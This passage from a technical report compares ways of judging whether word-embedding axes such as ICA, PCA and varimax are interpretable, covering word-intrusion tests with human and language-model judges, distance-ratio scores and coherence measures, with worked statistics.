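| All three people picked the intruder | 90 (9%) | not tested | 190 (19%) |
| All three people picked the same wrong word | 120 (12%) | not tested | 82 (8%) |
| Intruder found, GPT-3.5 | 292 (28%) | 274 (27%) | 467 (46%) |
| Intruder found, GPT-4 | 273 (27%) | not tested | 524 (51%) |

People found the intruder more often with ICA than with the raw axes, and the difference is too large to be a sampling accident. If each question were an independent trial, the difference of 108 would be about five times its standard error for a single judge. An earlier version of the study, Musil and Mareček (2022), *Independent Components of Word Embeddings Represent Semantic Features*, reported one person's scores as 475 for ICA and 369 for the raw axes, a difference of 106.

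Agreement between judges gives information that the averages don't. Three people guessing independently will all pick the intruder with probability $(1/5)^3$, or on about 8 of 1,024 ends. They will all pick the same wrong word four times as often, on about 33 ends. (Musil and Mareček give 8.1 as the baseline for both, which seems too low for the second.) On the raw axes, the judges agreed on a wrong word 120 times, far more than independent guessing would produce. They evidently shared some idea of which word looked odd, even when it was not the intruder.

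Such shared habits also produce some agreement on the right word. If three people all choose the same word for reasons unrelated to the axis, it will be the intruder one time in five. The 120 shared errors on the raw axes would then come with about 30 correct agreements due to chance, leaving roughly 60 of the 90. The same estimate leaves about 170 of the 190 for ICA, so ICA's lead grows. This correction is rough, because some shared errors are probably like *taxis*, where the judges understood the list correctly.

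People saw the top four words at each end of an axis, whereas GPT-3.5 saw four words that Musil and Mareček picked at random from the top 20. They repeated the GPT-3.5 test with five random sets of questions, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 12 for the raw and PCA axes and 6 for ICA. PCA scored 18 below the raw axes, a modest gap given this variation, but ICA scored 193 above PCA, which is far outside it. Musil and Mareček describe the GPT-4 test as covering a limited number of examples, and they report no standard deviation for it.

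Comparing ICA with PCA is more informative than comparing ICA with the raw axes. ICA's advantage over the raw axes could come from whitening or from the rotation. Whitening does not change the order of the words on a PCA axis, so only the rotation can explain a difference between PCA and ICA.

Musil and Mareček suggest that PCA scores poorly because it packs as much information as possible into a few axes and leaves most of the others as noise. This can only be part of the explanation, because their ICA axes come from the same 512 directions and several hundred of those axes are readable. The later principal components must therefore contain a lot of information that is mixed together.

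People judged only the ICA and raw axes, so the study has no human comparison with PCA. Neither people nor language models judged varimax axes, so the study doesn't show whether another rotation towards heavy tails would have done as well as ICA.

### Position bias and the level of chance

Language models tend to pick words in some positions of a list more often than in others. Musil and Mareček noticed this in their model even though they had put the words in random order. In the extreme case, with one random order per question, a model that always picked the third word would find the intruder 20% of the time, whatever the words meant.

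To correct for position bias, Musil and Mareček asked each question five times, rotating the words so that the intruder appeared once in each place. They counted the intruder as found if the model named it at least three times. A model that always names the third word gets exactly one of the five answers right and so fails every question. This method requires 25,600 prompts for each set of axes, because five sets of 1,024 questions are each asked in five orders.

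This rule also changes the score that a guesser would get. Musil and Mareček give the chance level as 20%, or 204.8 ends, which is correct for a person who answers each question once. If a model guesses independently all five times, it reaches three or more correct answers with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058,$$

or on about 59 ends. But a model sees the same five words each time, so its guesses are unlikely to be independent. If it always prefers the same word in whatever order the words appear, that word will be the intruder one time in five, and the chance level is 20% again. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. A model that names a favourite word 60% of the time and each of the other four 10% of the time would pass about 14% of the questions.

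Blind guessing cannot do better than 20% under this rule. At most one word can receive three of the five answers, and if nothing gives the intruder away, it is that word at most one time in five. GPT-3.5's 27% on the PCA axes therefore means that it recognised something there, however it guesses. The size of ICA's lead is less certain. Suppose a judge always finds the intruder at $m$ readable ends and guesses with success rate $g$ at the others. With $N$ ends and $c$ correct answers,

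$$c = m + g(N-m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{c-gN}{1-g}.$$

For GPT-3.5 the formula gives these estimates of the number of readable ends:

| Assumed guessing rate | Raw axes | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (always prefers the same word) | 108 | 86 | 328 |
| 5.8% (independent guesses) | 246 | 228 | 433 |

ICA comes first in both rows, but its advantage over PCA is nearly fourfold in the first and less than twofold in the second. The people answered each question once, so the right guessing rate for them is 20%, which gives 276 readable ends for ICA and 141 for the raw axes. A researcher could measure a model's guessing rate directly by giving it lists of five random words, with one chosen in advance as the intruder, and applying the three-of-five rule.

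An average score well above chance doesn't show which axes are readable. Identifying them takes many questions per axis. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, uses 24 to 54 five-way questions for each learned feature and calls a feature interpretable if the judge gets at least half of them right. Even with only 24 questions, the probability of passing by guessing is at most about one in a thousand. Applied to 1,024 ends, that threshold would let through about one by luck, compared with about 51 at the usual 5% significance level. This only works if the questions use different examples. Five orderings of the same five words are not five separate questions, although Musil and Mareček's five random draws from the top 20 words come closer.

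### Why ICA axes tend to be readable at one end

On most of Musil and Mareček's ICA axes, only one end has a recognisable meaning. To measure this, they assigned each word to the axis on which its absolute value is largest, then checked which side of each axis the assigned words lay on. On about 361 of the 512 axes, more than 70% of the assigned words lay on the same side. The other axes had few assigned words, scattered over both sides, which they interpret as noise.

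For their 2022 version, Musil and Mareček also hired an annotator to name both ends of every axis. The annotator found a meaning at one end of 378 axes, at both ends of 15 and at neither end of 119. When a one-sided axis had a name, it was always for the end with more assigned words. The annotator also missed the meaning of a few axes. One looked meaningless until Musil and Mareček searched the training corpus, which the annotator did not have, and found that its words came from one blogger's posts. The named axes tended to reappear when Musil and Mareček ran ICA again.

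This annotation is not a fully independent check, because the annotator could see the list of words assigned to each end as well as its top 50 words, and a very short list could suggest that the end was meaningless. GPT-3.5 is a more independent check because it saw only five words at a time. Its success at finding the intruder word for an end correlated at 0.65 with the share of the vocabulary assigned to that end.

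If every ICA axis has one readable end, a judge who understands the axes perfectly will find the intruder at 512 of the 1,024 ends, or 50%. Musil and Mareček therefore interpret their human scores on a scale from about 20% to 50%, which makes the 11-point gap between ICA and the raw axes quite large. A judge can exceed 50%, though, by guessing correctly at some of the unreadable ends. Finding every intruder at the readable ends and guessing the rest with 20% success would give a score of 614, or 60%. GPT-4 scored 524 on the ICA axes, slightly above 512.

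The limit also does not apply to axes that are readable at both ends. Musil and Mareček mention that the first principal component of word embeddings typically separates verbs from nouns, so both of its ends could pass the test. Testing both ends therefore puts ICA at a disadvantage against two-sided axes, while testing only the better end would favour it. If people only guessed at the unreadable ends of the ICA axes, those ends would account for about 102 of their 426 successes. The other 324 would come from 512 ends, a success rate of 63% instead of 42%.

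Results are easiest to interpret when a study reports the two ends of each axis separately. A study that tests only one end should choose it by a fixed rule, such as taking the end with the longer tail, before anyone judges the words. Choosing the end with the better result afterwards would give a guesser two attempts at each axis and raise the chance level from 20% to 36%.

### Hints and uncertain answers

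Each of Templeton's axes is labeled with the word or grammatical property it corresponds to, so Templeton tried giving judges the label as a hint. In one example, the hint was *ant* and the words were *beetle, insect, devote, bee, ants*. Judges found the intruder 84% of the time with the hint and 80% without it, a small difference that was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.04$). On the raw axes of FastText, another widely used embedding, they found it 31% of the time.

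A hint changes what the test measures, because a judge can compare each word with the hint and ignore whether the words go with each other. ICA axes do not come with labels, so someone would have to write one for each axis, and a poor label could lower the score of a good axis. Templeton's 80% is also not directly comparable with the 42% that ICA axes scored with human judges, because Templeton tested only the high end of each axis, drew candidates from the 20,000 most frequent words and removed any that contained capital letters. Removing those words would exclude most of the names in Musil and Mareček's lists.

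In a 2024 study, Prouteau and colleagues asked 19 master's students in language processing to find the intruder among four words. The students could mark one word, mark two if they were unsure, or answer that all four were consistent. The study covered SPINE, which turns ordinary embeddings into sparse ones, and SINr-NR, which builds embeddings from groups of words in a network.

| Answer | SPINE | SINr-NR |
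|---|---|---|
| Sure, and right | 36% | 35% |
| Sure, and wrong | 14% | 12% |
| Unsure between two words, one of them the intruder | 20% | 25% |
| Unsure between two words, neither of them the intruder | 10% | 11% |

In the remaining cases, the judges found all the words consistent or saw no consistency. With four words on the list, a random guess includes the intruder a quarter of the time if the judge names one word and half the time if the judge names two. The judges did better than chance in both cases, so their doubtful answers still contain information. But counting those answers as successes, which would raise the scores here to 56% and 60%, also requires a higher chance level.

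Prouteau and colleagues found low agreement between the judges, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26 for SPINE and 0.21 for SINr-NR, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They note that the extra answer options may have contributed. Kappa was 0.69 in the 2026 study, in which judges had to choose one of five words. Vocabulary size probably matters too. The French embeddings covered 323,000 words, and Prouteau and colleagues note that an earlier test of SPINE used only 15,000, which makes rare and puzzling top words less likely. A fair comparison of ICA, PCA and varimax should therefore use the same vocabulary and answer options for all three.

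### How closely language models match human judges

Researchers tried to automate the test before large language models existed. In a 2014 study described in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017), they trained a program to find intruders from statistics on how strongly words are associated in text. Language models have since made the task much simpler. For example, *S2WTM* (2025) uses GPT-4 in place of human judges to evaluate topic models, with three questions for each of 20 topics.

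The best recent evidence on whether language models agree with people on this task comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a language model's internal activity as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed judges four short passages that activate a feature and one that does not. People found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model they compared most closely with people, ranked the features in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

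The Pearson correlation with human scores depended on the model. It was 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.83 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that found just 27% of the intruders. Paulo and Belrose also found that people generally scored the features as more interpretable than the language models did, so the models did not seem to rely on patterns too obscure for people to see. Paulo and Belrose were themselves the human judges, which is a weakness of the study. They compared their scores with each other on only 40 features, with three to five questions per feature, and found a correlation of 0.87. On those features, Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one of them and 0.69 with the other.

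Paulo and Belrose also tested weaker activations, drawing all four activating passages for each question from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. Human accuracy averaged 78% in the highest tenth. Language models were less accurate on weak activations than on strong ones but stayed above chance. A similar test on ICA axes could use words ranked below the top 20 to check whether an axis keeps its meaning there.

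Agreement on one task does not guarantee agreement on other judgements of word lists. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to rate topics from 1 to 3 and found that the ratings missed subtleties in how people interpreted the topics. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) compared a language model's ratings with its success at finding intruders, using 90 topic models for each of three collections of texts. The two measures had rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.68, so a method can do well on one and noticeably worse on the other. *ProxAnn* (2025) applies a stricter standard to other topic-evaluation tasks, using a statistical test of whether a language model could replace one of the human annotators. Researchers could also use that test for word intrusion.

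Even if human and model scores correlate highly across axes, the model test may still be biased towards one method. In Musil and Mareček's study, GPT-3.5 scored 26 ends below the human average on the raw axes but 41 above it on the ICA axes. For GPT-4 the differences were 44 below and 98 above. Part of this may come from the different questions and the three-of-five rule. Another likely cause is general knowledge, because the ICA axes include many names of athletes, places and public figures, which a language model may recognise more often than a human judge. If so, the human test underrates ICA axes for readers who know the names, and the model test overrates them for everyone else. A direct check would give people and models the same questions about a random sample of axes from each method, including PCA and varimax, and compare the gap between their scores across methods.

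## Scoring axes by distances between words

People need a long time to judge hundreds of axes, and comparing several rotations means repeating the work for each one. Park and colleagues had 16 rotated versions of their embeddings, each with 300 axes, and considered human judges impractical. They adapted a score that Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*. This score, the distance ratio, keeps the top words and the intruder from the word-intrusion test but replaces the human judge with distances between embeddings. If the intruder lies much farther from the top words than they lie from each other, it should be easy to spot.

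### Computing the distance ratio

For each axis $a$, a researcher takes the top $k$ words, usually five. The intruder is a random word from the lower half of that axis that also ranks in the top 10% of some other axis. The researcher then computes the mean distance among the top words $w_1, \dots, w_k$ and the mean distance from them to the intruder $w^*$:

$$\mathrm{IntraDist}(a) = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\mathrm{dist}(w_i, w_j), \qquad \mathrm{InterDist}(a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(w_i, w^*).$$

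The score of a set of $d$ axes is the average ratio of the two:

$$\mathrm{DistRatio} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{a=1}^{d}\frac{\mathrm{InterDist}(a)}{\mathrm{IntraDist}(a)}.$$

In the earlier example with four words, before rotation, the top two words on the first axis are *cat* and *dog*, which are 0.14 apart. If the intruder is *bus*, it is 1.27 from *cat* and 1.13 from *dog*, or 1.20 on average, so the ratio is 1.20/0.14, or about 8.5. An axis with *cat* and *car* at the top and *dog* as the intruder would score 0.5, because *dog* is closer to the top words than they are to each other. A ratio of 1 means that the intruder does not stand out. Real embeddings score much closer to 1 than to 8.5, because words differ on hundreds of axes.

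A rotation leaves all these distances unchanged, so it can change the score only by changing which words rank at the top of the axes or which words qualify as intruders.

### Scores for varimax and related rotations

Park and colleagues trained skip-gram (a version of word2vec) and GloVe embeddings on English Wikipedia. GloVe learns from counts of how often words occur together. They used cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. They drew three intruders for each axis and looked only at its positive end.

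| Axes | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Factor parsimony | 1.300 | 1.102 |
| Quartimax | 1.479 | 1.248 |
| Varimax | 1.477 | 1.289 |
| Parsimax | 1.596 | 1.261 |

Quartimax, varimax and parsimax all improve clearly on the original axes in both embeddings. The distances between words are the same in every row of a column, so the rotations must have brought closer groups of words to the top of the axes. The evidence for which rotation is best is weaker, because parsimax leads on skip-gram, varimax leads on GloVe, and Park and colleagues give no margins of error.

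The rotated axes scored higher than the original ones in every test on skip-gram embeddings with 50, 100 and 200 axes. Sparse vectors with ten times as many axes scored lower than the original axes. Oblique rotations scored between 1.145 and 1.398 on skip-gram, below their orthogonal counterparts, but that comparison is less controlled because oblique rotations also change the distances used to compute the score.

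### Scores for ICA, PCA and varimax

In 2023, Yamagiwa and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the three methods. They trained skip-gram embeddings on text8, a 17-million-word English corpus, whitened them and computed four sets of axes. They used Euclidean (straight-line) distance and averaged ten runs with different intruders.

| | ZCA | PCA | Varimax | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ratio | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.57 |

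ZCA, which stays as close as possible to the original axes, scored barely above 1. Quartimax, parsimax and factor parsimony all scored 1.26, the same as varimax, because the four criteria have the same optimum on whitened data. ICA scored higher than varimax even when Yamagiwa and colleagues stopped its search early.

All four sets of axes are rotations of the same whitened matrix, so whitening cannot explain why ICA scores higher than PCA or varimax. The top words on the ICA axes are closer together, such as *windows, microsoft, linux, unix* and *os*.

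The result is also consistent with the word-intrusion test in which GPT-3.5 found far more intruders on ICA axes than on PCA axes. PCA scored slightly below the raw axes in that test but above ZCA here. This small reversal may not mean much, because the embeddings were different and ZCA axes are not exactly the raw ones.

### Why the two sets of scores are not comparable

Varimax scored 1.477 in one study and 1.26 in the other. The studies differ in several ways, so the higher score does not mean that the axes in the first study were easier to interpret.

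| | Park and colleagues | Yamagiwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | English Wikipedia, 1.7 billion words | text8, 17 million words |
| Different words in the matrix | 306,491 | 30,000 |
| Whitening | not mentioned | yes |
| Distance | cosine | Euclidean |
| Intruders per axis | 3 | 10 |

The choice of distance alone can account for a difference of this size. For two embeddings of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. If the top words are all about equally far from each other, and the intruder is about equally far from each of them, the cosine ratio is therefore roughly the square of the Euclidean ratio. In the four-word example, the axis that scores 8.5 with Euclidean distance scores about 137 with cosine distance. (The square of 8.5 is only 72, because the four words do not all have length 1.)

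Taking square roots roughly converts Park and colleagues' scores to a Euclidean scale. Their 1.477 for varimax becomes about 1.22, and their 1.596 for parsimax becomes about 1.26. Both are close to the other study's 1.26, but this could be a coincidence, because the training text and the whitening still differ.

The score also depends on how a study averages over axes. Park and colleagues describe their score as an average of ratios, but their printed formula divides one sum over axes by another. Suppose the intruder is at distance 1 from the top words on each of two axes, while the top words are 0.25 apart on one axis and 1 apart on the other. The average of the two ratios is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, but the ratio of the sums is 2/1.25 = 1.6. An average of ratios gives more weight to a few axes with very tight groups of top words. In their 2024 study, Yamagiwa and colleagues switched to the median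 over axes to limit the effect of such outliers.

If Yamagiwa and colleagues left the signs of the varimax axes arbitrary, their varimax score of 1.26 may be too low, and the square-root conversion helps to estimate by how much. Park and colleagues raised their varimax score from 1.477 to 2.004 by choosing the better end of each axis, which is a rise from about 1.22 to 1.42 on a Euclidean scale. The same gain would lift Yamagiwa and colleagues' varimax score from 1.26 to about 1.46. ICA would still lead with 1.57, but its advantage would shrink by about two thirds. This estimate is rough because it transfers a gain from one embedding to another, but it shows that the signs could matter a great deal.

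### How a heavy tail raises the score

The distance ratio is biased toward heavy-tailed axes. The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose the top words of an axis all have the value $t$ on it and are otherwise unrelated, so their values on the other $d-1$ axes are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, as on whitened data. The intruder has a value near 0 on the tested axis and random values on the others.

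Two top words do not differ on the tested axis. On each other axis their squared difference is 2 on average, so their squared distance is about $2(d-1)$. The intruder differs from a top word by $t$ on the tested axis as well, which makes the squared distance about $2(d-1) + t^2$. The ratio is therefore about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(d-1)+t^2}{2(d-1)}} = \sqrt{1+\frac{t^2}{2(d-1)}}.$$

On an axis with a normal distribution, the top five of 30,000 words lie almost 4 standard deviations above the mean. With 300 axes and $t = 4$, the ratio is 1.01. If the axis has a tail heavy enough that $t = 30$, the ratio is 1.58, even though the words still have nothing in common except their value on that axis.

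A similar formula holds if every embedding has length 1. Let the top words share the value $c$ on the tested axis and be at right angles to each other otherwise. The cosine between two of them is $c^2$, so their squared distance is $2 - 2c^2$. An intruder at right angles to all of them has a squared distance of 2, and the ratio is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{2-2c^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}.$$

The assumption of right angles is reasonable on whitened data. Yamagiwa and colleagues (2024) found that the cosines of random pairs of words centre on 0, with a standard deviation of only about 0.06.

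Solving the formulas for the shared value gives the size at which it alone would produce each published score.

| Axes | Distance ratio | Shared value $t$, whitened embeddings | Shared value $c$, embeddings of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.04 | 7 | 0.27 |
| PCA | 1.13 | 13 | 0.47 |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 19 | 0.61 |
| ICA | 1.57 | 30 | 0.77 |

The 2023 study does not make clear which column applies. Its appendix on the test defines the distance on the whitened embeddings and does not mention the rescaling to length 1 that Yamagiwa and colleagues generally use when they select words. They may have rescaled both to choose the top words and to measure distances, only to choose the words, or not at all. Anyone who wants to apply the formulas to these scores should check the published code first.

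If the distances come from embeddings that keep their original lengths, the tail probably explains only part of ICA's score. Kurtosis limits how far out five words can lie. On the median ICA axis of the English fastText embeddings in the same study, the average fourth power is about 33. Five words with the value $t$ contribute $5t^4/50{,}000$ to that average, so $t$ cannot exceed 24, even if the other 49,995 words contribute nothing. At $t = 24$, the ratio is 1.40. The text8 embeddings may have heavier tails, and some axes lie far above the median, so this is a plausibility check rather than a strict bound on the published score.

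The bias toward heavy-tailed axes still matters when comparing methods, because ICA tends to find such axes in word embeddings. ICA could score higher on the distance ratio even if its top words were no more closely related than those of other methods. A researcher can measure this effect by shuffling the values within each column of the matrix separately, which preserves the tail of every axis but gives each word an unrelated mixture of values. Any excess above 1 in the shuffled matrix's score comes from the tails alone, and a fair comparison would report it for each method.

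### Large values and high scores in practice

For each axis, Park and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the top words and compared this average with the axis's distance ratio. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.84 for quartimax, varimax and parsimax, and 0.54 for factor parsimony.

For varimax, the size of the top values correlated differently with the two parts of the ratio, at −0.84 with the distance among the top words but only 0.21 with the distance to the intruder. The formula for embeddings of length 1 predicts this pattern, since cosine distance ignores length. A larger shared value brings the top words closer together, while the intruder stays at about a right angle to them. With Euclidean distance on whitened embeddings, the heavy tail would instead move the intruder farther away.

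The correlation could arise even if the scores are not an artefact. When a group of related words stretches out in one direction, an axis along that direction will have both large values and a coherent list of top words. Park and colleagues interpret the correlation this way, as a sign that larger values make an axis more interpretable, but their data fit both explanations.

The same ambiguity affects Park and colleagues' largest gain. Parsimax scored 1.596 at the positive ends and 1.499 at the negative ends, so neither end is much better on average. On individual axes, though, a high score at one end tends to go with a low score at the other (correlation −0.73). When they chose the end with the larger absolute values on each axis, the score rose to 2.442. This gain of 0.85 is more than twice the 0.34 they gained by rotating the original axes.

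Some of the gain is probably real, because the tests with human judges and GPT-3.5 also suggest that many axes are readable at only one end. But the rule selects the end with the longer tail, and a longer tail raises the ratio by itself. Having people judge the ends selected by this rule would show how much of the gain is real.

### The effect of vector length

Yamagiwa and colleagues (2024) tested whether it helps to normalise the embeddings by dividing each one by its length. They used GloVe embeddings of 400,000 words and drew ten intruders for each axis. Normalising raised the scores of both PCA and ICA, and ICA scored higher than PCA with or without normalisation.

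They attribute the improvement to the choice of top words, since normalising favours words that belong mainly to one axis. Their plots of one ICA axis and one PCA axis show the distortion due to length disappearing after normalising.

Length also affects the ratio more directly, even if the top words stay the same. Suppose the top words have the value 10 on the tested axis and are otherwise unrelated, but their values on the other 299 axes have a variance of 2 instead of 1. Their squared distance from each other is about 4 × 299 = 1,196, and their squared distance from an ordinary intruder is about 100 + 3 × 299 = 997, so the ratio of the distances themselves is 0.91. After normalising, the shared value is $10/\sqrt{698} = 0.38$, and the ratio rises to 1.08.

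In this example the score improves by 0.17, although the list of words stays the same. The published improvement may come from both this effect and better top words. To separate the two, a researcher could select the top words with and without normalising, but compute all distances on the normalised embeddings.

Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, give evidence that words with large values on one ICA axis often have large values on others too. For each pair of axes, they squared every word's two values, multiplied the squares and averaged the products over all words. The average would be 1 if the axes were independent. It was 2.32 for an axis about DNA and one about acids, and words such as *ribose* have large values on both. The simple formula for whitened embeddings ignores such overlaps, which can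 make the top words of an axis closer together if they share a second meaning, or farther apart if each has a different one.

### Closeness as evidence of meaning

In the heavy-tail argument, the top words are treated as random points that happen to share a coordinate. One can object that training places related words close together, so a large value that several words share usually reflects a common meaning, and it is reasonable for such words to raise the score.

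Human ratings support the reply to some extent. Sun and colleagues compared word similarities in skip-gram embeddings with human ratings of word pairs. The rank correlation was 0.71 on WordSim-353 but only 0.36 on SimLex-999, which tests whether two words are similar in meaning and not merely related. Relatedness is often enough for reading an axis. For example, the top words on one of Oyama and colleagues' ICA axes are *beer, beers, ale, brewing* and *yeast*. Yeast is not similar to beer, but the topic of the list is still clear.

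Oyama and colleagues also tested whether overlaps between axes reflect meaning. For each of the 100 most skewed ICA axes, they gave GPT-4o mini the top five words and asked which of two other lists was more closely related to them, one from the axis with the greatest overlap or one from an axis with little overlap. It chose the list from the axis with the greatest overlap in 69% of the comparisons and the other list in 27%. The test measures relations between axes rather than within them, but it suggests that words with large values in common tend to be related in a way that an outside judge can recognise.

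How much of a high ratio comes from the tested axis, and how much from other similarities, can be worked out for embeddings of length 1. If two top words share the value $c$ on the axis, and $r$ is the cosine between what remains of them when the axis is left out, their full cosine is $c^2 + (1-c^2)r$. With an intruder at right angles to both, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r}}.$$

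The first factor is the heavy-tail effect, and the second depends only on how similar the words are apart from the tested axis. *Light* and *ultraviolet*, the top two words of the [spectrum] axis, have a cosine of 0.485, of which the axis contributes 0.296. This gives a first factor of 1.19 and a second of 1.17, for a ratio of 1.39. Without the shared axis, the two words would still stand out from an intruder, but the ratio would be much lower. Reporting both factors for all axes of each method would show whether this split is typical and whether ICA leads on both.

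Even the second factor measures only how close words are in the embedding, and close words do not necessarily share a meaning that a reader can recognise. Training may well have placed the words from the single blogger's posts in Musil and Mareček's corpus close together. That axis would then have a high distance ratio and still fail with a human judge. Neither Park and colleagues nor Yamagiwa and colleagues compare the ratio with human answers on the same axes, so it is unclear how often this happens. Measuring the distances in a second embedding, trained on different text, would at least reveal groups of words that are close only because of a quirk of the first corpus.

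## Scoring axes by the coherence of their top words

A coherence score measures how closely related the top words of an axis are, so it doesn't require an intruder word. Researchers developed these scores for topic models and later applied some of them to embeddings. Depending on the score, words count as related if they occur near each other in text, have similar embeddings, or belong to the same category in a human-compiled list.

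### Counting how often words occur together

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}.$$

A researcher estimates the probabilities by sliding a window, often ten words wide, over a large body of text called the reference corpus. $P(a)$ is the share of windows that contain the word $a$, and $P(a,b)$ is the share that contain both words. The score of an axis is the average (in some studies the sum) of the scores of all pairs of its top words (ten pairs for five words).

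PMI tends to be higher for rare words. Normalised PMI (NPMI) corrects for this by dividing PMI by $-\log P(a,b)$, the value PMI would have if neither word ever occurred without the other. NPMI runs from −1, for words that never occur together, to 1, for words that always do. The counts below are from an invented corpus of one million windows.

| Pair | Windows with each word | Windows with both | Expected by chance | PMI | NPMI |
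|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beer, yeast | 1,000 and 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 4.61 | 0.54 |
| city, town | 100,000 and 100,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1.61 | 0.54 |
| beer, integer | 1,000 and 2,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same NPMI, but PMI is almost three times as high for the rarer pair. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, found this bias in real topics. People gave the highest possible rating to both *electron, laser, magnetic, voltage, wavelength* and *city, county, district, population, town*. On a scale from 0 to 1, both topics had an NPMI of 0.52, but their PMI scores were 0.54 and 0.34.

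NPMI is still unreliable for pairs of rare words, because a single shared window or a setting in the code can change the score substantially. Suppose two words each occur in 100 of 100 million windows. If they share one window, their NPMI is 0.5, nearly as high as for *beer* and *yeast*. If they share none, the formula requires the logarithm of zero, so programs add a small constant to $P(a,b)$. The NPMI is then 0 with a constant of $10^{-12}$ and −0.25 with $10^{-16}$.

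*Inducing Interpretability in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) applies the idea to embeddings by treating each axis as a topic and adding up the PMI of its top entries. *Interpretable probabilistic embeddings* (2017) uses coherence to compare skip-gram axes with those of embeddings whose values are probabilities. It represents each axis by the words with the highest values, which leaves out the negative end of the skip-gram axes.

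### Comparing the embeddings of the top words

Some related words, such as *minister* and *chairman*, may appear in similar sentences but rarely in the same one, because they fill the same role. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the top words captures this kind of relation, and it requires no outside data if those embeddings are the ones being evaluated.

A coherence score based on the cosines between an axis's top words has the same bias towards heavy-tailed axes as the distance ratio if the cosines come from the embedding being tested. Taking the cosines from embeddings trained on other text removes this direct effect, because the words' shared value on the tested axis no longer enters the calculation. Lau and colleagues include a score of this type, which represents each top word by the words that occur within five places of it in Wikipedia.

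*Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) adapts coherence to axes whose top entries are whole sentences, and reports higher scores for sparse embeddings than for dense ones. Making the embeddings sparse changed more than the direction of the axes, so the result does not show how a rotation alone would affect coherence.

### Matching top words to lists of categories

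Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, object to scores computed only from the embedding, because an embedding can group words in ways that people would not. They built a dataset, SEMCAT, from word lists made for teaching. It sorts 6,559 words into 110 categories, such as cooking and geography, with an average of 91 words each.

Let $S_j$ be the set of words in category $j$ and $n_j$ their number. The score of the positive end of axis $i$ for that category is

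$$\mathrm{IS}^{+}_{i,j} = 100 \times \frac{|S_j \cap V_i^{+}(\lambda n_j)|}{n_j},$$

where $V_i^{+}(m)$ is the set of the top $m$ words on the axis. Şenel and colleagues recommend $\lambda = 5$. For a category of 40 words, one then looks at the top 200 words of the axis, and if 10 of the 40 are among them, the score is 25. The axis keeps its best score over both ends and all categories, so its arbitrary sign does no harm.

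Taking the best of 220 scores also raises the score expected by chance. If every category had 91 words, the top 455 of 50,000 randomly ordered words would contain 0.8 words from a given category on average, for a score of 0.9. The best-scoring of the 220 categories would typically have four words in the top 455, for a score of 4.4. Şenel and colleagues therefore scored a matrix of random numbers for comparison, and the raw axes of GloVe embeddings scored close to it. They also found that 255 of the 300 raw axes passed a test for a normal distribution, so most had no heavy tail for a top-word score to detect.

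Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2020) later relaxed the score in *Imparting interpretability to word embeddings while preserving semantic structure* so that an axis could match part of a category. They replaced $n_j$ in the formula with whichever number between a minimum, $n_{\min}$, and $n_j$ gives the highest score. (The printed formula doesn't cap the score at 100, so anyone who reuses it should check whether the code does.) They tested it on GloVe embeddings trained to place 300 word groups from *Roget's Thesaurus* on 300 assigned axes. Five people found the intruder on 71% of these axes, compared with 28% of the raw ones, and the category score also rose.

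| Axes | Category score, $n_{\min}=5$ | Category score, $n_{\min}=10$ | Correlation with human word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw GloVe | 29 | 19 | 0.55 |
| Projections onto 300 random words | 48 | 34 | 0.12 |
| Projections onto the averages of the *Roget* groups | 65 | 54 | 0.25 |
| Trained towards the *Roget* groups | 65 | 46 | 0.58 |

The second row shows that a top-word score can rise without any search for structure. Şenel and colleagues made these axes by picking 300 words at random and measuring how far every other word points in the direction of each. The score rises by almost two thirds, presumably because the top words of such an axis are mostly neighbours of the chosen word. The new axes overlap so much that similarities between words are nearly useless. A rotation preserves similarities, but it too can raise the score by pointing axes at any tight group of words.

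The choice of $n_{\min}$ also affects the comparison. The last two sets of axes tie when a category needs at least five words, but differ by eight points when it needs at least ten. A comparison of rotations should therefore report scores for several values of $n_{\min}$.

Category scores favour axes that match an everyday concept on the list. Şenel and colleagues removed groups whose words share only a part of speech and several that contained proper names. An ICA axis for surnames or basketball scores would therefore score low, as would an axis of grammatical words. The 2020 study also scored parsimax axes, but it shows the results only in a chart and does not include ICA or varimax.

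| Score | Outside data | Axes it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | reference corpus | rare words that occur together |
| NPMI | reference corpus | narrow topics and fixed expressions |
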